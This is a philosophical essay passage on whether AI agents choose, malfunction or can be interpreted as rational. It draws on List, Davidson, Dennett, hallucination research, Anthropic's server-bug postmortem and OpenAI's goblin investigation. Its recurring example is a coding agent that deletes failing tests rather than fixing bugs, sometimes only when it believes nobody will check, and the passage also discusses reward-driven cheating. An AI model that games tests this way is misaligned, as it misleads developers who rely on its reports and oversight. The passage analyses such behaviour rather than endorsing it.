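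David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a more serious difficulty about the sign. If the sign guarantees the decision, then something before the decision determines it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide the other way after giving it. Frankfurt had partly anticipated this, saying that the sign could belong to an early phase of deciding and that nothing need have determined that phase. But someone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives can then reply that Jones's freedom lay in the early phase, before Black had a sign to act on. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example designed to avoid such objections. Even some philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism reject Frankfurt's strategy. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and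 the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* calls it a bad argument for a view that its author shares.

Alvarez's reply bears most directly on agency. She denies that Black could make Jones *act*. If Black stimulates Jones's brain so that his finger jerks and fires a gun, Jones has not moved his finger. Black can guarantee the movement but not the action, so Jones keeps the power not to act. This seems right about the jerking finger, but less clearly right if Black gives Jones an overwhelming desire and Jones acts on it. Alvarez thinks that even addicts keep the ability to resist their desires, in which case Black cannot guarantee that Jones will act. If some desires are irresistible, her reply does not defeat Frankfurt's case.

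### Options in a deterministic system

Engineers design computer circuits to be deterministic, so that the same internal state and input always lead to the same next state. Even the random numbers that software uses to pick tokens usually come from a fixed procedure that starts from a stored number called the seed. A coding agent may therefore seem never to have more than one option.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) argues that they can. List defines a system as having free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and controls its actions, meaning that its intentional states are the difference-making causes of those actions. His argument about alternatives depends on levels of description. A micro-state describes the system completely, down to its logic gates. A macro-state describes it more coarsely, for example by what the agent believes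 and wants, and many micro-states can realise the same macro-state. An action that is possible given the macro-state may not be possible given the micro-state.

For example, a toy system might have four micro-states. States s1 and s2 both realise the macro-state "undecided", in which the agent has seen the failing test but has not yet formed an intention. State s3 realises "test deleted", and s4 realises "bug repaired".

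| Micro-state now | Next micro-state | Macro-state now | Next macro-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | s3 | Undecided | Test deleted |
| s2 | s4 | Undecided | Bug repaired |
| s3 | s3 | Test deleted | Test deleted |
| s4 | s4 | Bug repaired | Bug repaired |

Every micro-state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic at the micro-level. A macro-state can be followed by any macro-state that one of its micro-states leads to in one step. "Undecided" can be followed by either "test deleted" or "bug repaired", so the system is indeterministic at the macro-level, although nothing random happens. In a real coding agent, s1 and s2 might have the same model, files and conversation, and differ only in the seed.

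Even a tossed coin has more than one macro-level possibility. Its macro-state "in the air" has two possible successors, but the coin does not choose between them. List therefore counts macro-level possibilities as options only if the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent that makes choices. He also argues that such explanations need options. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter could choose between parties, considered them in some way and selected one on that basis. Someone who asks why a car failed to stop rather than stopped likewise assumes that stopping was possible.

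Steward would not accept these options as real. If the system was in s1, it was never going to repair the bug, and repair looked possible only because the description "undecided" leaves out the detail that ruled it out. The disagreement is largely about which facts to hold fixed when we ask what someone can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Keyne, who hands his wallet to a mugger demanding his money or his life. Keyne could have refused if we hold fixed only his control of his arm and his knowledge of what refusing would involve, but not if we also hold fixed that he is rational and values his life far more than his money. The encyclopedia reports no consensus about which facts to include.

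List's choice of facts suits the programmer's question. Someone who asks why the agent deleted the test instead of repairing the bug wants to know about its instructions, beliefs and goals, and a complete list of logic-gate states would not help. But the toy example shows only that there were alternatives. If s1 and s2 differ only in a seed, nothing the agent believed or wanted determined which alternative occurred. List's condition of control has to fill this gap by requiring that the agent then form an intention, and that the intention make the difference to what it does.

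### Choice without unpredictability

List disagrees with some writers on AI who have tied free will to unpredictability, and gives himself as an example. He prefers not to drink alcohol, so he always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still makes a choice.

Martin Luther's refusal to recant his criticism of the Catholic Church is a more dramatic case. Luther supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other," though Alvarez notes that witnesses did not record these words, which seem to be a later addition. Daniel Dennett used the story to argue that a free choice does not require alternatives. List and Alvarez both reply that Luther was able to recant but found doing so unacceptable. As List puts it, Luther could have recanted only by abandoning his values.

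If they are right, a coding agent that deletes the test in every run may be choosing just as much as one that deletes it in half of them. Repeating the task shows how consistent the behaviour is. A better test of whether it is a choice is to change the agent's reasons, for instance by telling it that someone will restore any deleted test, and see whether its behaviour changes in a way that makes sense.

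### Ties

Sometimes the reasons do not favour any option. In the traditional story of Buridan's ass, a donkey midway between two equal piles of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. People rarely get stuck like this. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), distinguished choosing an option because one prefers it from picking one of several options without preferring any. A shopper who picks a tin of soup from a row of identical tins has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take that particular one. An observer who looked for such a reason would not find it, but the shopper would not be irrational. Some puzzling details of an AI system's behaviour could be picks, such as which of two equally good names it gives a file. Deleting the test was probably not a pick, because there were reasons against it.

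Ruth Chang thinks that picking is inappropriate when the decision is important. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, describe her example of a person who must decide between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist, and who has weighed every consideration without finding that either career is better. She could toss a coin or go through the reasons again. Chang would prefer that she commit herself to one consideration, such as her secret love of sequins, and thereby make it a reason for joining the circus. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason, because its force comes from an act of will. She describes the options in such hard choices as "on a par", which does not require them to be exactly equal. If the two careers were equal, a slightly higher salary in one would decide the matter, but in hard choices it often does not.

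Swanepoel and Corks argue that AI systems cannot create reasons in this way, and so lack a hallmark of agency. They discuss ensembles, which are groups of neural networks that vote, for example on whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. A rule for breaking ties may favour the animal that was more common in the training data, compare the networks' average confidence, use the network with the lowest index number, or draw a random number. Swanepoel and Corks contrast these methods with a human manager's choice between two equally good job candidates. She decides that one candidate's membership of a debating club will be her reason for hiring that person.

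The photograph is a poor test because whether it shows a dog is a question of fact. A person who could not tell should not settle it by an act of will either. Using a rule based on the training data or the networks' confidence is a way of looking for more evidence, like a manager rereading the applications. If this turns up any, the options were not really tied.

It is also doubtful that people meet the standard. Swanepoel and Corks suggest that voluntarist reasons may explain why ties so seldom paralyse people, but picking would explain this equally well. The manager might have picked a candidate first and noticed the debating club afterwards. If the candidates were equal, drawing lots might have been fairer. A person who always tossed a coin in such cases would still act intentionally the rest of the time, so creating reasons does not seem necessary for agency.

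Later decisions can help us tell commitment from picking. If the manager has committed herself to valuing debate, this should affect whom she hires next. Similarly, suppose a language-model agent has two equally good ways to repair a bug, writes that it will use the shorter one because short code is easier to maintain, and then favours short code for the rest of the project. Its behaviour would match that of someone who had made a commitment. Swanepoel and Corks would probably reply that it has no self to commit, since they hold that agents need a sense of "I". But then their argument rests mainly on the lack of a self, and the way AI systems break ties adds little to it.

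### Sampling and choosing

A language model's output involves a selection at every token. The network gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power of x, and the sum covers all possible tokens j, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly the software favours high scores. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 0.5, the formula uses exp(4) and exp(2), and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. As T approaches 0, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 1. Tokens with equal scores have equal probabilities at any temperature.

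Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that drawing a token from such probabilities is not a choice. A random draw involves no weighing of options and no commitment to the result, even though variation between runs may look like a choice among alternatives. Steward's discussion of radium supports this. A radium atom may or may not emit a particle at noon, and nothing determines which. Steward once thought this gave radium a two-way power. She now thinks the atom has only a general power to emit particles and no power to emit one *at noon*, because the timing does not depend on anything about the atom at that time.

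Keshet argues more broadly that language models are not the kind of agents that can bear moral responsibility. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the system itself and not just for its users. It also requires the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. Keshet compares a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer is only malfunctioning, because the reading means nothing to it. If language models are like thermometers in this respect, they can malfunction but cannot be irrational.

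List could agree with all of Keshet's claims about randomness. In List's view, chance does not produce choice, but a system that samples its outputs at random may still make choices. Sampling belongs to a low-level description of the system, as the firing of neurons does for a person. For List, whether the system chooses depends on whether we also need a higher-level explanation in terms of beliefs, goals and options. Lowering the temperature almost to zero removes nearly all the randomness, and it would be strange if this created or destroyed a capacity for choice. If there is any choosing, it lies in how the network arrives at its scores and in how the text it has already written affects later scores.

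Keshet's reply to views of this kind is that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs may help us predict it without making the beliefs real. This is a good objection to anyone who defines belief by the success of such predictions, but List treats an explanation's success only as evidence that the things it describes exist, just as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence that gravity exists. To answer List, Keshet would need to show that an explanation without beliefs and goals works at least as well.

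Keshet's case relies partly on how developers train language models. Keshet describes training as predicting the next token in human text, with no sampling until the model is in use. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which uses sampling during training. Reinforcement learning does not prove that a model has goals, but it means we cannot conclude that a model lacks them from next-token prediction alone. Keshet also says that even reasoning models do not respond to reasons. We can partly test this by changing the reasons a model has and observing what it does. Such a test would not show whether the model's states mean anything *to it*. On this point, Keshet and List seem to disagree about what agency requires rather than about how language models work.

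The definition of choice may also affect how people ought to treat AI systems. List argues that a system could in principle choose without being conscious. He also separates choice from moral responsibility, which requires a capacity for moral thinking. Great apes, for example, plausibly have free will in his sense but largely lack that capacity. On these definitions, a coding agent could choose to delete a test without feeling anything or deserving blame. Other writers attach more moral weight to agency. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) makes it one of three necessary conditions for personhood, along with self-awareness and the ability to understand other minds. The paper suggests that it might be wrong to control AI systems that met the conditions for personhood. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) goes further and considers it a realistic possibility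 that robust agency, which involves capacities such as planning and reasoning, is enough for moral status even without consciousness.

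## The view that design and training explain odd decisions

A programmer who wants to know why the coding agent deleted the test can ask what its developer built and trained it to do, and where the design or training went wrong, without first settling whether the agent chose to delete it. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the design stance. People often take it towards machines. When a car won't start, for example, the driver checks the battery rather than looking for a motive.

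The case for treating AI systems in the same way is strong. Every language model has a design and a training history, whether or not it has beliefs and goals, so this kind of explanation does not depend on any disputed claim about machine minds. Developers can use it to identify what to repair and to predict which errors to expect. For example, a model that learned from text is more likely to invent an obscure person's birthday than the capital of France. But to say that something "went wrong" we need a standard, and for AI systems there are at least two.

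### Two standards of function

A system or part malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. For tools and machines, the obvious standard is what the designer intended. The philosopher Karen Neander observed that a brake is a brake because of what its makers meant it to do, so a brake that cannot slow the car is still a brake, though a defective one.

Hearts had no designer, so many philosophers use selection history to explain what hearts are for. Imperfect Cognitions (2022), a philosophy blog, describes the etiological theory of function, which holds that a thing's functions are the effects it was selected for. Animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive. The thumping noise hearts make did not help, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. A heart therefore malfunctions if it cannot pump, but not if it pumps well in silence.

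Training by reward resembles natural selection because the trained network has some of its dispositions as a result of the scores they earned. Unlike natural selection, which works on populations that reproduce, training repeatedly alters a single network. But the theory arguably requires only that a feature is present because of what it did, and this can be true of a network's dispositions.

The two standards usually agree, because developers choose rewards that fit their intentions. They may differ in the case of the deleted test, because the reward was for passing tests. If deleting tests earned reward during training, the deletion is a malfunction by the designer's standard but not by the standard of what training selected.

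In List and Menzies's terms, passing the tests made the difference to the reward. A correct repair that failed a badly written test would have earned nothing, and a trick that passed would have earned the full reward. So training selected for passing tests rather than for repairing bugs, even though most of the rewarded attempts were probably real repairs.

### Whether software can malfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two ways an artefact can malfunction. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it usually starts the engine but fails whenever the gap meets the flywheel. An artefact *misfunctions* if it can do its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. One model of film camera took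 good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. The side effect has to be avoidable to count as a fault. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor is faulty because other ovens cook without doing so, but petrol cars aren't considered faulty for polluting.

They argue that, strictly speaking, software can do neither. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies x by y but types a plus sign. Every copy of the program then adds x and y. No copy is less reliable than the others, and each does exactly what its code specifies, so the error is the programmer's. If one copy behaves differently from the rest, the fault is in the hardware or in another program, such as the compiler, which translates code into instructions a processor can run.

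Floridi and colleagues argue that a whole type of software can misfunction only in a loose sense, when it has a bad side effect that a comparable type lacks. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types in English, then switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. This version misfunctions as a type if a rival word processor handles the same steps without restarting.

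All copies of a language model share the same learned values, just as all copies of the faulty program share its plus sign. If the model tends to delete tests, no copy is defective compared with the others. On this account, the model can misfunction only as a type, and only if a comparable model could do the same work without deleting tests. That seems possible, because GPT-5 cheated little when Zhong and colleagues gave it strict instructions.

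De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the argument assumes software is a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. In practice, software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and programs are involved in creating and running it. It can therefore sometimes perform worse without a hardware failure or a design error.

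Language models seem to strengthen this reply, because nobody writes their learned values by hand. Floridi and colleagues could answer that choosing a reward is part of designing a model, so a badly chosen reward is a design error. This answer keeps responsibility with the developer, where it probably belongs, but it extends the term "design error" to behaviour that nobody designed.

### Hardware, code and weights

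When a coding agent deletes a test it should have kept, the cause may be in the hardware, the code or the network's weights (the numbers set during training).

In a hardware fault, a chip fails and the computer gets a calculation wrong. In a software bug, the hardware correctly carries out mistaken instructions. Imperfect Cognitions gives the example of a coding error that stops a word processor from deleting text. The computer is still doing everything its builders made it to do, though they may never have imagined a word processor. An editing tool that empties files when it should save them has the same kind of bug.

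A model can also output a command to delete the test when its chips work and its code correctly computes what the weights imply. An engineer could then inspect every chip and every line of code and find nothing to repair.

| What happened | By the designer's standard | By the standard of what training selected | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Malfunction | Malfunction, if it disturbs what the network computes | Replace the part |
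| Software bug | Malfunction | Malfunction, if it disturbs what the network computes or how software uses the result | Correct the code |
| Correctly run weights, unwanted result | Malfunction | No malfunction, if the behaviour earned reward | Change the training or the instructions |

### Thai in an English reply

In late August 2025, a few people who asked Anthropic's model Claude a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, such as the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of an answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the characters to a faulty configuration of some of its servers, so looking for Claude's motive would not explain them. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. The same error put obvious syntax mistakes into code. Engineers reversed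 the change on 2 September.

Two other bugs overlapped with this one. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August in how the company distributed its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

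The remaining bug could remove the most probable token from consideration. Before picking a token, the software finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. A compiler fault sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

Anthropic's engineers had unknowingly hidden this fault. In December 2024 they noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. The cause was that some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as most probable. In August 2025 the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault.

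Engineers took weeks to find the causes. Users began to complain in early August, but at first the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually isolated it in a short piece of code that failed on Google's specialised chips and gave correct results on ordinary processors. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

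The stray characters and missing tokens were malfunctions by both standards, because Anthropic did not want them and they did not follow the probabilities that training had produced. A user who saw only the replies would have had little evidence of the cause and could easily have mistaken the pattern for a whim, since the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The case also gives some support to de Haas and Houkes. The token disappeared in 2024 because of a compiler option that was working as its makers intended. One can still call this a design error by Anthropic, which had left the option on, but no part had failed to meet its own specification.

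### Guessing that pays

Many strange answers come from systems that are working properly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

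Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at the end of this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The share of facts that appear only once is used to estimate how many facts the text leaves out. The proof relies on the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from invalid ones, so a model that cannot recognise the right birthday will sometimes produce a wrong one. The result does not apply to a model that has learned to decline such questions.

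Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but the usual benchmarks discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores repairs to real software by running tests, so a model that says it cannot find the repair scores no better than one that submits a broken patch.

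If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model whose answer has probability p of being correct has an expected score of p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even for a randomly guessed birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and less than 1, and abstaining still earns 0. The expected score for answering is

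p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side expands to p − pt − t + pt. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. So answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds t.

If t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% likely to be right can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which does not fit its own formula. The version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has 3.)

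The choice of scoring rule can reverse the order of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini wins. With a penalty of 3 points, it would score 24 − 225 = −201 on every hundred questions, and the newer model 22 − 78 = −56. (Nobody had told either model about such a penalty, so they might have answered differently if it had applied.)

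Under OpenAI's published guidelines, it is better for a model to admit uncertainty than to give a confident answer that may be wrong. A model that invents a birthday is therefore malfunctioning by its developer's standard, even though the usual scoring rewards such an answer.

The derivation proves that guessing raises the score, but not that the scoring made the models guess. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed effect is indirect, because developers use test scores to choose their data, methods and models.

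An experiment in the 2026 paper supports one step of that route. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 questions twice, and withheld the answer whenever the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. Every model made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to reject the improvement. This is good evidence about the incentive, but weaker evidence about what happened in any particular model's training.

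A student who wanted as many points as possible would follow the same rule, answering when p > t. But the model's behaviour fitting this rule is not by itself evidence that the model wants points. A process that keeps whatever scores well can produce the same behaviour even if nothing in the system calculates an expected score or cares about it.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation into why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. When it rose again with GPT-5.4, staff found that the word was especially common among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its uses of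 "goblin", which works out at roughly 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain some of this, but they did not mention goblins. OpenAI therefore compared outputs that the model had produced for the same tasks during training, some with the creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the playful Nerdy style had also, without OpenAI's knowledge, tended to favor these words, giving higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets.

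The habit then spread. The training program applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet goblins became more common without them too, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which playful answers earned reward, some of them contained goblins, and developers used the model's own answers as examples for later training. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and a further search turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

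OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the instruction allowed mentions that were unambiguously relevant.

A goblin in an otherwise good answer about tax is a misfunction in Floridi and colleagues' sense, because the answer serves its purpose but has an avoidable side effect. If the standard is what training selected, the classification depends on where the goblin appears. Training rewarded goblins under the Nerdy instructions. Elsewhere, they were at first more like the thumping of the heart, a by-product of selection for something else, though later training on the model's own answers may have reinforced them directly.

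The same care is needed in explaining the deleted test. An agent may delete tests because deletion itself earned reward, or because a reward for getting past errors in some other setting also affected its behavior here. A developer who wrongly assumed the first explanation might correct the wrong reward.

OpenAI could examine its own rewards, training data and traffic, which outsiders usually cannot do, and its evidence is coherent. However, it reports no experiment in which it trained the same model again without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test. The company also explained the behavior only after it appeared. An engineer can predict from a thermostat's design what it will do in a cold room, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted the goblins from the Nerdy reward. It is easy to invent an explanation based on a network's training after the fact, so comparisons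 like the one between outputs with and without goblins are needed to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

### Why on this occasion?

Suppose a user asks a model about tax and the answer mentions a goblin. OpenAI's investigation explains why the model tended to mention goblins, but the model had the same tendency when it answered thousands of other questions without mentioning one. The same objection applies to every explanation from design or training, because it explains why a model has a disposition but not why the disposition showed itself on a particular occasion. Similarly, a glass's fragility only partly explains why it broke, because the glass was just as fragile the day before.

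One reply is to add the trigger to the explanation. The glass broke because it was fragile and someone dropped it. For a language model, the circumstances include the instructions, the files, the conversation so far and the random draw that picks each token. Selecting the Nerdy personality was one trigger, and the lack of a permitted way to give up seems to have been another in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. Engineers can look for triggers by changing one circumstance at a time. If two runs differ only in the random draw, there may be no further explanation for why one of them contained a goblin, just as there may be none for why a die landed on four.

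This reply seems sufficient for the goblins, but less clearly so for the deleted test. An agent might delete tests whenever it reads that nobody will review its work, whether in a user's message, a code comment or a calendar entry showing that the reviewer is on holiday, and whether in English or in French. These triggers share no words, only what they imply about the reviewer. The obvious summary is that the agent deletes tests when it believes nobody will check, which explains the behaviour by citing a belief.

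The network's training history does not show that "belief" is the wrong label for its sensitivity to this kind of information. A defender of the design view may be right that training produced the sensitivity and that the label is only a convenient one. Evolution likewise explains why people like sugar, but a man who takes a second slice of cake still takes it because he wants it and can see that there is some left.

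## The view that agents must be interpreted as mostly rational

According to interpretivism, to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted as having them. The claim that a coding agent deletes tests when it believes nobody will check is therefore true if it is part of the best interpretation of the agent's behaviour. This view limits how irrational a system can be, because an interpretation explains behaviour by showing how it makes sense. If a system's behaviour made no sense at all, the system would have no beliefs or desires, so nothing in it could be irrational.

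### Charity

Davidson imagines two people watching a ketch, a two-masted yacht, sail past. One of them, who has good eyesight and a clear view, calls it a handsome yawl, which is a similar boat with its second mast further back. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, but more probably he uses the word "yawl" for ketches. His companion cannot tell what he means without assuming something about what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson proposes assuming that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, and working out the meanings from there. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, though Davidson thinks an interpreter has no choice but to follow it.

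Beliefs and desires depend on each other in the same way. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, mentions a man standing under a tree. His standing there is a sign that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry.

Davidson, in *Mental Events*, compares ascribing attitudes to measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. Someone whose results broke this rule would conclude that he had failed to measure length, not that the rods were exceptions to the rule. Davidson thinks consistency has a similar role in ascribing beliefs and preferences. The comparison is loose, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But we can only recognise such a circle if the person's other preferences are orderly enough for us to tell what the person prefers.

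An agent's irrational acts are therefore always exceptions to mostly rational behaviour. Some coding agents have reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them. We can say that such an agent acted against its judgement only if we treat the sentence it wrote as a judgement, and we can do that only if the commands it runs usually fit what it writes. If they never did, the sentence would not be a judgement.

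Psychologists have found many systematic errors in human reasoning, but identifying such errors still requires charity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The experimenters could only detect this error by assuming that the participants understood the question, knew what money was and preferred to keep it. The experiment counts against the idea that people are perfectly rational, but Davidson did not hold that view.

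### The man who went back for the branch

Davidson still has to explain how a mostly rational person can act against his own better judgement. *Paradoxes of Irrationality* adapts a story from Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He gets off, goes back and returns the branch to the path. Davidson adds that the man thinks going back is not worth the time and trouble, but does it anyway.

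Davidson rejects two traditional explanations of why a man might get off a tram when he knows he should stay on it. The first, which Davidson associates with Plato, is that nobody knowingly acts against his own best judgement, so the man must have changed his mind. The second is named after Medea, who begs her own hand not to kill her children, and holds that an alien force overpowers the person's will. Neither fits, because the man gets off calmly and still knows that he should stay on.

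On Davidson's account, the man's worry about the branch gives him a reason to go back, though one that he thinks is weaker than his reasons for staying on the tram. The worry also makes him ignore his own principle that he should do what he judges best, all things considered. That step is irrational because the worry, a mental state, causes it without being any reason for it.

Mental causes that are not reasons are common between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my desire causes you to come in, but your reason for coming is that you want to see the flower. Davidson suggests that one mind can likewise contain partly separate groups of beliefs and desires, each mostly rational within itself, and that a state in one group can cause a state in another without being a reason for it. He may not need this division, since the idea of a mental cause that is not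 a reason seems to provide most of the explanation of irrationality.

*A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* objects that if something other than a reason causes a person to go against his judgement, he is hardly free, and so may not be an agent at all. The paper allows that this objection may not be decisive, and Davidson has a fair reply. The man goes back to protect passers-by, which is a reason, so he acts intentionally. Only his neglect of the principle has a cause that is not a reason.

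The same account could apply to a coding agent that writes that it should leave the tests alone and then deletes one. Its goal of clearing the error would be a reason to delete the test. The goal would also cause the agent to disregard its own conclusion, but would not be a reason to do so. Such explanations can easily go too far. If we add that the agent valued a clean test run more than following its own conclusions, the deletion is no longer irrational. If we instead attribute too many contradictions to the agent, it no longer has a settled judgement to act against.

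### Dennett's three stances

Dennett approached interpretation through prediction, and asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves.

From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the computer's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would be hopelessly laborious for a chess move, but it is how we know that nothing will happen if the computer isn't plugged in. From the design stance, he relies on how the program works and assumes that every part does its job. From the intentional stance, he also assumes that the design is good. He works out the best move given the computer's goals and information, and expects the computer to make it. That information may be wrong, and may include facts about him, such as a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

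Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Which stance to take depends on one's purpose. An opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the program takes the design stance, and someone repairing the machine takes the physical stance.

The beliefs an opponent ascribes need not appear anywhere in the program. In a later essay, Dennett reports that the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. Moving the queen out early is a beginner's mistake because the other player can gain time by attacking it, so the remark helps an opponent plan. But according to Dennett, nothing in the rival program states this policy, and the tendency results from many parts working together.

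Suppose a chess program leaves its queen where a pawn can take it. The opponent first suspects a trap and looks for a goal or information that would make the move sensible. Dennett observes that we treat people the same way. When someone does not respond as we expect, we suppose that they did not hear, or do not know English, before we question their rationality. If there is no trap and the program repeats the blunder, the opponent may conclude that it looks only three moves ahead, and is then predicting from the design stance. If the program starts making illegal moves, the opponent may suspect a broken part and call a repairer.

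Dennett describes this retreat as gradual. If a creature drew a simple inference about some subjects but not others, we could interpret it by listing the subjects. But each new exception makes our predictions more cumbersome, until we have stopped assuming rationality and are just describing how the creature works. At that point it is natural to say that the creature has a flaw or has malfunctioned, rather than that it has reasoned badly.

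This is sensible advice for a programmer who finds a deleted test, but looking for reasons first can waste time. A faulty server configuration caused the stray Thai characters in Claude's replies, and someone determined to find a motive for them could have searched for weeks.

An interpreter also needs a reason to expect rationality. Dennett imagines explorers who find strange creatures on a distant planet. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, the explorers can expect them to pursue what they need in ways that usually work. Training by reward gives a similar reason to expect a language model to be good at whatever earned reward. But this reason is weaker when the model's circumstances differ from those of its training.

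Dennett considers an intentional explanation always provisional, because it assumes intelligence without explaining it. He compares this to taking out a loan, since the theorist must eventually explain that intelligence by describing parts too simple to need any.

### List's stricter test

List uses Dennett's method but rejects interpretivism, since he treats the success of an intentional explanation only as evidence of agency. He also requires more than usefulness and would ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent explained its behaviour *clearly* better than not doing so.

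List argues that a chess computer fails this test. We can say it considers its options and chooses the move that best serves its goal. But we can also describe it, without goals or choices, as a system whose states are arrangements of pieces, with a fixed rule that leads from each arrangement to the next. List thinks this second description explains the computer's moves about equally well and is by some standards simpler. A thermostat fails for the same reason.

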